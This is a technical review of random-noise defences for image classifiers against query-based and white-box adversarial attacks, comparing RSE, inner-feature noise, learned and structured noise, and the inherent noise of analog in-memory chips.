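Square Attack, the random-search attack in AutoAttack, needs no gradient. It recolours a randomly placed square, submits the image, and keeps the change only if the correct class's lead over the next-highest class has shrunk. In *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), it fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on every image, with an average of only 115 queries.

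RayS needs only the network's predicted labels. It searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest to the original image, and stores the shortest distance found so far. For each new direction, it first checks whether the network misclassifies the image at that distance. If the label is still correct, RayS drops the direction after that single query. Otherwise, it uses binary search to find the new, shorter distance.

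### How noise misleads the search

A small change to the input changes the model's output only slightly, so a little noise can hide the difference. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.5 of the 255 colour steps, to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The correct class's lead in probability then varied from query to query with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

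Suppose a step lowers the true lead by 0.002. The difference between two noisy answers has a standard deviation of 0.057, so the attacker sees the lead fall only 51% of the time. Square Attack would then reject this step almost half the time, and would accept a step that raises the lead by 0.002 almost as often as it accepts this one.

Labels are more stable than scores, but decision-based attacks work close to the boundary, where labels are least stable. In the same study, noise of 0.01 changed the label of 2.1% of clean images but about 25% of the queries made during four decision-based attacks. If the network mislabels an image by chance during a RayS attack, the attack may record a distance that is too short and later reject good directions because they cannot match it.

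Noise hinders white-box attackers less than score-based attackers. Each backward pass gives a white-box attacker a slope for all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, while each query gives a score-based attacker only one noisy value of the lead.

### The randomized feature defence

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, moved the noise to the hidden states. Their defence adds weak Gaussian noise after one or more layers of a trained network and answers each query from a single noisy pass. Unlike RSE, it involves no retraining or averaging.

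They assume that such weak noise leaves the network's average output unchanged. If so, every adversarial example for the original network remains adversarial for the defended one, and the noise only makes it harder to find.

Their main theorem concerns the probability that a random search makes the wrong choice, by accepting a bad step or rejecting a good one. Suppose the attacker adds a random step with standard deviation s to each colour value, and the defender adds noise with standard deviation σ to each value of a hidden state h. To a first approximation, the step changes the lead by an amount with standard deviation s‖∇ₓL‖. The noise changes each answer by σ‖∇ₕL‖, and the attacker compares two answers, which adds a factor of √2. The ratio of noise to signal is therefore

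r = √2 · (σ/s) · (‖∇ₕL‖/‖∇ₓL‖)

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the probability of a wrong choice rises with arctan(−1/r). Under the same approximation it is exactly arctan(r)/π. An attacker who submits each image M times and averages the answers divides r by √M:

| Ratio r | One query per image | Average of 10 | Average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 40% | 24% | 9% |
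| 10 | 47% | 40% | 25% |

The probability never exceeds 50%, at which point the attacker is choosing at random. Beyond a certain level, more noise lowers accuracy without confusing the attacker much further.

The attacker controls s and can outweigh the noise by taking larger steps. The ratio of gradient lengths depends on the network and the current image. Nguyen and colleagues found that, in VGG19 on CIFAR-10, this ratio rose after one step towards an adversarial example, so the attacker's search should become harder as it proceeds.

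For a single image, adding noise at one layer confuses the attacker no more than adding it at another for the same loss of accuracy. According to the formula, noise confuses the attacker most at the layer with the largest gradient, but it also harms accuracy most there. A noisy pass misclassifies the image when the noise outweighs the lead, and this depends on the same product, σ‖∇ₕL‖.

The choice of layer can still matter across a whole dataset. Suppose one photograph has a lead of 10 and another has a lead of 1. A layer where noise shifts the first lead by 2 and the second by 0.3 is better than one where it shifts both by 0.3, because the first photograph can tolerate more noise. Nguyen and colleagues found that the deeper layers of VGG19 have this advantage, while adding noise at the first few layers works about as well as adding it to the input.

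They also tested the gradient's role by adding the same amount of noise to one layer at a time. In ViT, a vision transformer, from layer 1 to layer 11, the average gradient length fell from 0.615 to 0.214 and accuracy after 1,000 Square queries fell from 77.3% to 48.3%. VGG19 fits the theory less well. Layer 15 had a longer gradient than layer 1 (1.710 compared with 1.324) but lower accuracy under Square (50.6% compared with 56.7%).

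### Results on pretrained networks

For the main comparison, Nguyen and colleagues chose noise levels that cost each network about 2% of its clean accuracy. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with 10,000 queries each. The table gives the remaining accuracy, and DeiT is a second vision transformer:

| Network | Attack | No defence | Input noise | Inner noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Square | 0.0% | 17.8% | 22.2% |
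| VGG19 | NES | 0.0% | 11.5% | 28.4% |
| ResNet50 | Square | 0.2% | 39.8% | 41.5% |
| ResNet50 | NES | 4.3% | 41.5% | 40.6% |
| DeiT | Square | 0.0% | 66.0% | 69.0% |
| DeiT | NES | 0.8% | 67.1% | 65.3% |
| ViT | Square | 0.0% | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| ViT | NES | 7.3% | 59.2% | 58.1% |

Both kinds of noise help a great deal against an attacker who does not account for them. The advantage of inner noise over input noise is much smaller. It is clear for VGG19, but for the other models inner noise leads by 2 or 3 points under the Square attack and trails slightly under NES. With 1,000 images, chance could explain differences of this size.

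The match in clean accuracy is also only approximate. VGG19 actually lost about 3 points with either kind of noise. At a nominal loss of 1%, inner noise kept 21.6% accuracy under the Square attack and input noise kept 6.9%, but the true loss was 1.6 points for inner noise and 1.0 for input noise.

Input noise did better than inner noise against SignFlip, a decision-based attack that flips the signs of randomly chosen parts of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, VGG19 kept 86.0% accuracy with input noise, 76.5% with inner noise and 6.4% with no defence. For ResNet50 the figures were 85.5%, 82.5% and 20.5%. RayS, which uses only the model's predicted labels, was more effective than the score-based attacks even against defended networks.

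Inner noise works especially well with adversarial training. After 1,000 queries from the Square attack, a small CIFAR-10 network kept 32.5% accuracy with adversarial training alone, 37.6% with inner noise alone, and 77.8% with both. Adversarial training makes adversarial examples rarer, and the noise makes the remaining ones harder to find.

Combining noise with adversarial training also helps against attackers who have a network of their own. Such an attacker can compute gradients on that network and use queries only to refine them. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* tested one such attack, Subspace, on ImageNet. Small input noise alone could not stop the attack, but adding adversarial training reduced its success rate from 100% to 42.4% after 20,000 queries. Nguyen and colleagues left transfer-based attacks to future work.

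### When the attacker repeats each query

An attacker who knows about the noise can submit each image several times and average the scores. This is the black-box version of EOT, and it uses up the query budget quickly. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with VGG19, which had a clean accuracy of 94.9% with either kind of noise. Square Attack left the following accuracies:

| Total queries | Queries per image tried | Input noise | Inner noise |
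|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 27.1% | 58.4% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 10.5% | 45.5% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2% | 23.1% |

The first and last rows use the same number of queries. Averaging ten queries per image leaves the attacker only 1,000 different images to try, but it lowers accuracy far more than trying 10,000 images once each. Inner noise still preserves more accuracy than input noise, including on ResNet50 (21.1% compared with 13.3%). But the test stops at ten repeats, with no sign that accuracy has reached its lowest point.

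Repeating each query and averaging the results does not help the NES attack. With inner noise and the same total of 10,000 queries, ten-fold averaging weakened the attack, raising VGG19's accuracy from 77.9% to 86.0%. A likely reason is that NES already averages over many directions, which cancels part of the noise, so repeats mainly leave it with fewer steps.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found the same pattern with input noise of 0.02 and a fixed budget of 10,000 queries. Ten-fold averaging reduced the Square attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 30.1% to 12.1%, but increased the NES attack's failure rate on ImageNet from 76.2% to 78.1%.

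Qin and colleagues also argue from theory that averaging gives an attacker only limited help, but their argument relies on a loose estimate. They derive an upper bound on how far a gradient-estimating attack remains from its goal, and the loose estimate produces a term that stays large however many answers the attacker averages. With unlimited repeats, the attacker sees the averaged function without noise, and averaging over Gaussian noise never makes a function steeper. The attack should therefore work about as well as on an ordinary network.

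Their other bounds have a similar weakness as evidence of protection. One is an upper bound on the number of queries an attack needs, and it grows with (σ/s + 0.71)². If the noise is as large as the attacker's steps, the bound is about 6 times its value without noise, and if the noise is 20 times as large as the steps, it is more than 800 times that value. But an upper bound does not rule out an attack that needs far fewer queries, so a defender would need a lower bound.

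The attacker can also take larger steps. Qin and colleagues found that NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10 when its steps were as large as the noise, both at 0.01. They criticise earlier work, including *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, for overlooking this and overestimating how well small noise defends a model. This tactic has a limit, because a large step gives a poor estimate of the local slope. On ImageNet, increasing the step from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

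### Retests in 2026

Dashtbani and colleagues tested the randomized feature defence independently, with an L∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. They had to search for a suitable noise level for each network because Nguyen and colleagues report only the loss of accuracy. The best standard deviations ranged from 0.35 for VGG-16 to 3.0 for an ImageNet ResNet-50, so the defence requires calibration, though no training.

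In a test on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Square Attack ran for 1,000 steps with varying numbers of queries per step. It succeeded on 58.9% of images with one query per step, 66.8% with five and 71.6% with ten. With ten queries, about 28% of the images were still classified correctly, reasonably close to the 21% to 23% that Nguyen and colleagues found for other networks. In a separate test on 1,000 images, the attack succeeded on between 84% and 87% with 25 to 100 queries per step.

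Input noise sometimes defended better than inner noise in these tests. Without averaging, an L2 version of Square Attack on ImageNet succeeded on 68% of images with inner noise and on 28% to 30% with input noise. However, input noise reduced clean accuracy by 0.9 to 2.1 points, compared with 0.2 for inner noise, so this comparison is also uneven.

Dashtbani and colleagues propose Random Logit Scaling, which multiplies all logits by a single random number, redrawn for each query. The scores fluctuate but the label never changes, so clean accuracy stays the same and decision-based attacks work as well as before. With factors between 0.5 and 1,000, attacks that averaged ten repeats of each query succeeded 42.5% of the time, and those that averaged 25 or more succeeded 70% to 76% of the time.

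An attack that needs no repeated queries may work better than averaging against this defence. The defence multiplies all logits by the same random number, which leaves their ratios unchanged, and the paper's threat model lets the attacker see the scaled logits. Dividing the logits by their Euclidean norm would cancel the random factor.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, replace randomness with a fixed change to the returned probabilities, so that the gradient an attacker infers from them points in a misleading direction. They argue that averaging removes random variation but not a constant bias. The defence leaves the predicted label unchanged and adds about 15% to the running time.

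On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries and no averaging, the Square attack succeeded on 30.7% of images against this defence, 47.3% against Random Logit Scaling and 80.5% against input noise of 0.01. Javeri and colleagues list the randomized feature defence as a baseline but give no results for it.

The adaptive test is not very demanding. On an ImageNet transformer, ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images, compared with 24.0% for a version that averages answers and 30.1% for one that reverses direction whenever it gets stuck. Averaging identical answers only wastes queries, so we can learn little from these figures about an attack designed to undo the bias. The argument about averaging is still sound, and it explains why weak noise offers such limited lasting protection, because weak noise adds variation but hardly any bias.

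### RSE compared with small input noise

*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* compared RSE with much weaker noise on the image alone, using a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. It tested four decision-based attacks with an L2 budget of 1.0 and 10,000 queries. Besides the Boundary attack, these were HopSkipJump, which adds gradient estimates to it, Sign-OPT, which estimates how the distance to the boundary changes with direction, and GeoDA, which treats the boundary as locally flat. The attacks succeeded as follows:

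| Defence | Clean accuracy | Boundary | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.2% | 89.2% | 76.5% |
| Input noise of 0.01 | 90.6% | 20.0% | 22.8% | 22.7% | 12.4% |
| RSE | 83.4% | 19.8% | 18.7% | 23.4% | 20.5% |

The two defences give similar protection here, but RSE lowers clean accuracy by about 7 points more. Many of the successful attacks on RSE are probably ordinary classification errors, since RSE misclassifies 16.6% of clean test images and Sign-OPT's success rate stayed at 18.7% from 2,000 to 10,000 queries.

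The study also tested HopSkipJump against the small input noise with majority voting, where the attack repeats each query and uses the most common answer. With 10,000 queries in total, five votes per image lowered its success rate from 22.7% to 18.2%, because the repeated queries left fewer for additional steps. With 200,000 queries, 20 votes per image raised its success rate from 31.0% to 46.6%. The study emphasises that voting is inefficient, but it would still help an attacker who can make 200,000 queries.

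Qin and colleagues compared RSE with input noise under score-based attacks, on a larger CIFAR-10 network and with an L∞ budget of 0.05. They tuned the attacker's step size and averaged up to ten answers, whichever worked best. SignHunter, in the last column, is a random search that flips the signs of parts of the perturbation. The table gives the percentage of attacks that failed, so higher is better for the defender:

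| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES | Square | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 93.6% | 5.0% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| RSE | 84.1% | 39.6% | 24.3% | 22.1% |
| Input noise of 0.05, with noisy fine-tuning | 92.4% | 51.6% | 37.8% | 40.7% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 80.7% | 49.9% | 47.6% |
| Adversarial training and input noise of 0.05 | 87.4% | 84.2% | 73.0% | 73.7% |

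Weak noise on an ordinary network offers little protection against these stronger attackers, and RSE does better under the NES and Square attacks. But after brief fine-tuning on noisy images, the network can tolerate input noise of 0.05. This version beat RSE under all seven attacks in the study, and its clean accuracy was 8 points higher. Adversarial training alone also beat RSE under most of the attacks.

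RSE has a particular disadvantage against query attacks because it averages several passes before it answers. Qin and colleagues point out that such defences put a heavy load on the server and help the attacker estimate the gradient more accurately. Against a defence that answers from one pass, the attacker would need 50 queries to get a score as steady as the one RSE gives in a single query when it averages 50 passes.

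## How much noise should be added, where, and of what shape?

Liu and colleagues set RSE's noise levels by hand, one for the image and another for all the hidden layers, and drew every noise value independently. Later researchers have added the noise in other places, learned its level during training, and used correlated noise values.

### Four pairs of noise levels

The RSE paper tested four noise levels on VGG16 with CIFAR-10, using the same noise in training and at prediction. The standard deviations for the image and the hidden layers, respectively, were (0, 0), (0.05, 0.02), (0.1, 0.05) and (0.2, 0.1). More noise made the network more robust to the C&W attack, except under the weakest attacks (c at or below about 0.01), where the noisier networks were less accurate. Liu and colleagues chose the highest noise level.

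On VGG16, that pair of noise settings is very unlikely to have lowered clean accuracy by more than 2 points, but in the black-box tests RSE lowered it by about 8 points on a ResNet-20 and about 12 on a larger network.

The strongest pair of noise levels tested performed best, so even stronger noise might have done better. Liu and colleagues also conclude that image noise and inner noise are both beneficial, but they increased the two together in this experiment, so the results can't separate their effects.

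The effect of a noise level depends on the size of the values it is added to, so Dziedzic and Krishnan used the standard deviation of each convolution layer's inputs as a guide and tuned the first layer separately from the rest. For photographs of house numbers, they chose 0.08 for the first layer and 0.07 for the others, well below RSE's levels for CIFAR-10.

The type of noise seems to matter much less. Dziedzic and Krishnan tried Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise in RSE and found no real difference in robustness. One would expect this, because a convolution adds up many noise values. A 3 × 3 filter over 64 grids sums 576 of them, and the sum is close to Gaussian whichever of the three distributions the values come from.

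### Image, hidden layers or weights?

Dziedzic and Krishnan also tested the positions separately, again with VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and the C&W attack. RSE's usual combination of 0.2 on the image and 0.1 in the hidden layers was more robust than hidden-layer noise of 0.1 alone. It was also more robust than image noise alone at either 0.2 or 0.3, so raising the image noise to 0.3 did not make up for removing the hidden-layer noise.

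The benefit of using 13 noise layers instead of one is less clear. The tests used the version of the C&W attack from the RSE paper, which most likely draws the noise once per step. The network with 13 noise layers probably has noisier gradients, and some of its advantage may come from that.

Noise can also be added to the weights, but Dziedzic and Krishnan found this much less effective than adding it to the features. They explain that a network has about ten times as many feature values as weights, and that the features have a standard deviation about ten times as large, so there is more room for variation.

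The first reason doesn't hold for VGG16, the network tested, whose convolution layers have about 14.7 million weights but receive only about 185,000 values for one CIFAR-10 image. The second reason explains why features tolerate a larger σ, but adding larger noise to larger values doesn't necessarily disturb them more.

A single weighted sum w·h suggests another reason to put the noise on the features h rather than the weights w. Training with noise on the features favours short weight vectors, which also limit how far an attacker can shift the sum. Noise of standard deviation σ on the weights gives the sum a standard deviation of σ‖h‖₂, so training favours small features instead, which don't limit the attacker in this way at that layer. In a convolution, the same noisy weight also applies at every position of the image, so the errors at different positions are correlated and later layers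 can't easily average them away.

### Letting training set the level

Parametric noise injection replaces the hand-set level with one that the network learns. Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, add noise to a set of numbers v, which can be a layer's weights, its hidden values or the image:

ṽᵢ = vᵢ + α · ηᵢ, with ηᵢ ~ N(0, s²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the numbers in v, and α is a trainable scale, one for each layer. An α of 0.1 means noise a tenth as large as the layer's own variation, whatever units the layer uses. Backpropagation treats each noise draw as a constant, so the gradient for α is

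∂L/∂α = Σᵢ (∂L/∂ṽᵢ) · ηᵢ

and α changes at each training step along with the weights. All the scales start at 0.25.

Learned noise scales shrink to almost nothing under ordinary training. In a ResNet-20 with noise on its weights, all 20 scales ended below 0.01, and the network had 0% accuracy under PGD. Noise normally raises the mean training loss, and gradient descent can lower it most easily by reducing the noise. RSE avoids this only because its noise levels are fixed.

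Rakin and colleagues therefore combine the method with adversarial training, giving equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on PGD examples. Noise makes it harder for PGD to raise the loss, so some noise now pays for itself. But it has to be on while PGD generates the training examples, as these CIFAR-10 results show:

| Training | Scales in the first five layers | Clean accuracy | Under PGD, 8/255 |
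|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.002 to 0.004 | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, noise off during the attack | four at most 0.005, one 5.856 | 71.0% | 18.1% |
| Adversarial, noise on during the attack | 0.049 to 0.771 | 84.9% | 45.9% |

Even in the last row, the other 15 scales ended at 0.033 or less. Training kept noise in the early layers and nearly removed it from the rest.

Plain adversarial training kept 39.1% accuracy under the same attack, so learned weight noise added almost 7 points. Learned noise on the hidden values gave about 43.7%, and noise on the image gave 43.3%. Weight noise was therefore the best of the three, which contradicts Dziedzic and Krishnan, but its lead was only about 2 points, and the attack was a seven-step PGD that seems to have used one noise draw per step. When Dziedzic and Krishnan averaged the gradients over noise draws, feature noise with adversarial training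 did best in most tests. They had set the level of that noise by hand because learning RSE's levels in this way usually made the noise too weak.

When the learned noise was switched off at test time, the network with weight noise kept 31.5% accuracy under PGD, below the 39.1% of plain adversarial training. Its weights had not become more robust, and the whole gain depended on having the noise on. Larger networks did better with the noise off. A ResNet-56 kept 41.6%, compared with 40.1% for plain adversarial training.

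Rakin and colleagues argue that misleading gradients do not explain the gain, because accuracy stopped falling after 40 attack steps. Adding steps is a poor substitute for averaging the gradient over noise draws. *Learn2Perturb* (Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues, 2020) averaged it over 80 draws, and parametric noise injection kept 48.7% accuracy, compared with 49.4% for their ResNet-18 under the ordinary attack. If both figures are for the same network, averaging made little difference. Plain adversarial training gave that network 43.9%, so most of the lead appears to be real, at least against PGD with few steps.

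These results were good when the method appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2019. The best accuracy under attack was 49.1%, on a widened ResNet-20 that reached 46.1% with plain adversarial training. The leading adversarially trained network on RobustBench now reaches 75% under AutoAttack, which is a much stronger attack.

Jeddi and colleagues point out that the learned noise keeps shrinking even with adversarial training. Their own method learns a separate level θ for every hidden value and adds a term to the loss that rewards noise:

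−γ · √θ / τ

τ grows slowly during training, so the reward fades and the network can settle. Training alternates between the weights and the noise levels, and a fixed minimum stops any level from reaching zero. The network kept 53.3% under the 80-draw attack, about 5 points more than parametric noise injection. However, the amount of noise now depends on γ and on the minimum, which someone still has to choose.

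### Why direction matters

All of this noise is independent across hidden values. Correlated noise can be strong in some directions of the hidden space and weak in others, including directions that combine many hidden values.

For example, suppose a hidden state has two values, a and b. The value a is 1 for ships and −1 for trucks. The value b reflects something irrelevant, such as the brightness of the sky, but in the training photographs it happens to be 0.1 for ships and −0.1 for trucks. A classifier might learn to answer "ship" whenever a + 2b is positive, which gives a ship a score of 1.2. If an attacker can lower a by only 0.2 but b by 1, the score falls to −1 and the classifier answers "truck".

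Strong noise on b solves this. The small difference in b between ships and trucks is now useless, so retraining reduces the weight on b to almost zero. The altered ship then scores about 0.8 and keeps its label.

Noise on a mostly causes errors, because a noisy pass is wrong whenever the noise carries a across 0. The table compares three ways of dividing the same total variance of 2, for a classifier that goes by a alone:

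| Standard deviation on a | Standard deviation on b | Single passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.32 | 0.50 | 22% |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 16% |
| 0.50 | 1.32 | 2% |

Noise along the harmless direction b therefore reduces accuracy far less than the same amount of unstructured noise. Averaging many passes would remove the errors in all three rows because the boundary here is straight, but it may not do so in a real network, where boundaries bend and classes lie closer together.

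### Noise shaped like an attack

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, apply this idea to real networks. They took it partly from research on the mouse visual cortex, where the activity of neurons seems to vary most in directions that are irrelevant to the task. An earlier method, colored noise injection, learns correlated noise by backpropagation, but Preble and colleagues note that its inventors applied it to the weights. They measure the correlations instead:

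1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Attack the training images, run each original and its altered copy through the first few layers, and record the difference between the two hidden states.
3. Compute the covariance matrix C of these differences, which contains the variance of each hidden value and the extent to which each pair changes together.
4. Rescale C so that the average variance per hidden value has a chosen size.
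5. Add Gaussian noise with covariance C at that layer, freeze the layers before it, and retrain the later layers on clean images.

To draw noise with covariance C, one multiplies a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers by a matrix A that satisfies AAᵀ = C. Freezing the early layers also prevents training from making their outputs so large that the noise has little effect.

The main experiments used a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, with noise after the second convolution layer and an average variance of 2. "Diagonal" noise keeps the separate variances in C but drops the correlations. "Unstructured" noise has the same variance everywhere. With perturbations of 0.16, about 41 of 255 brightness steps, the accuracies over ten runs were:

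| Attack | Full covariance | Diagonal | Unstructured | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| Single gradient step | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| Square Attack | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

AutoPGD is the form of PGD used in AutoAttack. (The text of the paper gives 55%, 34% and 24% for AutoPGD at almost the same strength, but these are close to its results for 0.10, so the table is more plausible.)

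Noise in the three convolution layers always worked better than noise in the fully connected layers after them, and the first two convolution layers were the best positions against AutoPGD. The benefit of correlated noise also depended on the layer. At a strength of 0.10, full covariance noise in the second layer gave 54%, compared with 37% for diagonal noise and 26% for unstructured noise. In the first layer, diagonal noise was best at 56%, and the other two gave about 50%.

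The method hardly needs attacked images, because the covariance C can also be computed from images with plain Gaussian noise added. When Preble and colleagues did this, at a strength of 0.18, accuracy under AutoPGD was 33%, compared with 25% when they computed C from AutoPGD images. At a strength of 0.04, it was 69%, compared with 72%.

The likely reason is that C mainly describes how the early layers respond to any small change in the image. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the hidden state with respect to the image. Image noise with variance σ² then produces hidden-state noise with a covariance of roughly σ²JJᵀ. Full covariance noise resembles image noise that has passed through the early layers, so it covers the directions in which an attacker can move the hidden state. Unstructured noise puts some of its variance in directions that hardly any change to the image can reach.

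Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.45 to the image protected the network about as well as structured noise on the hidden states against weak and moderate attacks, but less well against strong ones. Combining weaker image noise with structured hidden noise worked better than either alone, especially against strong attacks.

Noise along some directions in C can harm classification, however, because attacks are designed to move an image across the decision boundary, and the changes they cause include directions that separate the classes. Clean accuracy fell as the noise grew, and networks with full covariance noise taken from attacks had a higher training loss than those with diagonal or unstructured noise. Preble and colleagues acknowledge that they have probably not found the ideal shape.

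For ordinary image defects, the shape of the noise has to match the defect. On motion-blurred images, the network with noise shaped by motion blur reached 64% accuracy, while every other version, including the network without noise, reached about 30%. Noise shaped by one defect usually helped little against another.

They repeated the attack test with a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, adding the noise after its first block. Full-covariance noise again gave the best accuracy under PGD at 4/255 and 8/255, if its strength suited the attack. This test had only four runs per setting.

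Adversarial training still kept more accuracy than structured noise under PGD at 0.10 on Fashion-MNIST (74% versus 57%). Structured noise can work without attacked images, as the Gaussian version shows, but it doesn't replace adversarial training where robustness is the goal.

All these accuracies may be too high. Preble and colleagues generated their attacks with a standard library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and do not mention averaging over noise draws. They also do not say whether the attacker computed gradients on the noisy network or the original one. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did less damage than AutoPGD. The opposite result would have suggested that AutoPGD's gradients were unreliable, but this is only weak reassurance because noise hampers Square Attack too.

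Averaging gradients over several noise draws could also change the ranking of noise types. Full-covariance noise is strongest in the directions to which the network is most sensitive, so it may scatter the gradients more than unstructured noise does. Testing with a single-draw attack would then overstate the advantage of full-covariance noise.

### Noise along the classifier's weights

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, recommend almost the opposite shape. They add correlated noise just before the last layer and train it to be strong along that layer's weight vectors, which in the example means along a. With two classes, they prove that an attack can raise the error rate of a single noisy pass by at most

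Δ / √(2π · wᵀΣw)

Here w is the weight vector, Σ is the covariance of the noise, and Δ is the most an attacker can shift the score. The noise adds variance wᵀΣw to the score, so the loss includes a term that decreases as this variance grows.

Stronger noise lowers the bound on how much an attack can raise the error rate, but it can also raise the total error rate. In the example, with the score equal to a and Δ = 0.2, increasing the noise on a from 0.5 to 1.32 lowers the bound from 16 percentage points to 6, yet the error rate under attack rises from 5% to 27% because the stronger noise causes many errors by itself. Training can make up for this by moving the classes further apart, and it evidently did, since clean accuracy stayed at 93.2%, though nothing in the loss stops Δ from growing at the same time.

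On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, without adversarial training, the network kept 71.4% accuracy under PGD with 50 noise draws per step, compared with 55.9% for a version with independent noise.

Stronger tests in the same paper cast doubt on these figures. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 49.0%, while PGD with 100 restarts reduced it only to 71.2%. Eustratiadis and colleagues conclude that black-box attacks are no stronger than white-box ones, but they compare PGD only with an attack that changes a few pixels. Raising the budget from 1/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy only from 73.2% to 69.7% under PGD and from 51.7% to 48.8% under Square Attack. Chance errors over many attempts may explain much of the damage at 1/255. But PGD is probably not following a useful gradient, since a budget 16 times as large lowered accuracy by less than 4 points.

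There may be a simple way round this defence. Only a linear layer follows the noise, so the average logits are exactly those of the network without noise. When Eustratiadis and colleagues averaged the logits of ten draws, accuracy under PGD fell from 71.4% to 68.8%. An attacker can switch the noise off and attack the fixed network with exact gradients. With two classes, any image that crosses the fixed network's boundary is misclassified in more than half of the noisy passes.

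The same attack would be a good test of the defence in *Rethinking Feature Uncertainty in Stochastic Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which also adds noise just before the final layer and simply rewards its variance in every dimension. The paper reports 79.6% accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 for a ResNet-18 without adversarial training. That is higher than the best AutoAttack result on RobustBench, but the paper's attack settings don't include averaging over noise draws.

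## Does inference noise protect analog chips and language models?

RSE has to generate its noise and run extra passes to average it out. Analog chips are inherently noisy because they calculate with electric currents instead of exact digits. Language models normally run without such noise, but several recent defences add it to the vectors that represent a user's prompt.

### How an analog chip multiplies

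Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying vectors by matrices of weights, and an ordinary processor has to keep fetching those weights from memory. Analog in-memory computing leaves the weights where they are. A grid of wires called a crossbar has a small device at each crossing, and the device's conductance (how easily it lets current through) represents one weight. In the simplest design, the inputs are voltages Vⱼ on the rows. Each device passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage, and the currents in each column add up:

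Iᵢ = Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ · Vⱼ

For example, 0.1 volts across 100 microsiemens and 0.2 volts across 50 microsiemens produce a total current of 10 + 10 = 20 microamperes. The whole matrix multiplication happens in one step, and Klein notes that it takes orders of magnitude less energy on analog hardware than on digital hardware.

Many such chips use phase-change memory. *The Role of Phase-Change Memory in Edge Computing and Analog In-Memory Computing* explains that the material in this memory can switch between a disordered and a crystalline state, which lets a device store many different values.

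Some of the noise stays fixed after programming. A device that should have a conductance of 50 may end up at 52, so the current in the example is 20.4 microamperes every time. Other noise changes during operation. If the same device fluctuates between 51 and 53, the current varies between 20.2 and 20.6. The amplifiers at the end of each column add more noise. Fixed noise turns the network into a slightly different deterministic network, while changing noise makes it a stochastic classifier, like RSE.

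### Attacks on a real chip

Early studies of this effect relied on simulated hardware. One of them was Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, ran the first experiments on an actual chip, an IBM prototype with 64 crossbars and room for about 4.2 million weights. They used a small residual network for CIFAR-10 and compared five versions:

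| Version | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network | 88.42% |
| Retrained with noise on the weights | 87.80% |
| Retrained, on simulated low-precision digital hardware | 86.56% |
| Retrained, on the simulated analog chip | 84.85% |
| Retrained, on the real analog chip | 84.31% |

They attacked each version with PGD, Square Attack and OnePixel, which changes only a few pixels. They measured each attack's success rate on images that the network classified correctly before the attack. All three attacks succeeded most often against the original network and least often against the real chip. The simulated chip gave similar results to the real one.

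The retrained network was harder to fool even when it ran without noise, so part of the protection comes from training. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2025) also found that training with device imperfections significantly improved robustness, even with limited knowledge of which imperfections would occur later.

The chip is hard to compare with other defences. Lammie and colleagues plot the success rates as curves along which the number of attack steps and the size of the perturbation increase together, so they give no single success rate for a budget such as 8/255. They also did not test an adversarially trained network.

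### Which noise sources matter

Lammie and colleagues simulated chips, each with only one source of noise, to find out where the robustness came from. They placed the noise either on the weights or on the crossbar's output, and either fixed it at programming or redrew it during operation. They adjusted the strength so that each source lowered clean accuracy by 5%. This required a standard deviation of about 0.4 for output noise and 0.12 for weight noise.

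Output noise protected the network better than weight noise under all three attacks. Lammie and colleagues attribute this to weight noise's dependence on the input. A device multiplies its error by the incoming voltage, so an input of zero produces no error, whereas output noise is equally strong for every input. They also conclude that the location of the noise hardly matters, but this experiment cannot show that, because the two sources differ in both location and dependence on the input.

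Under PGD, fixed noise protected the network as well as redrawn noise did. This is surprising if the attacker knew the fixed values, because they are then part of the network and the gradient is exact. The result would be easier to explain if the simulation drew new fixed values between the attack and the test, as if the attacker had prepared the images on a different chip.

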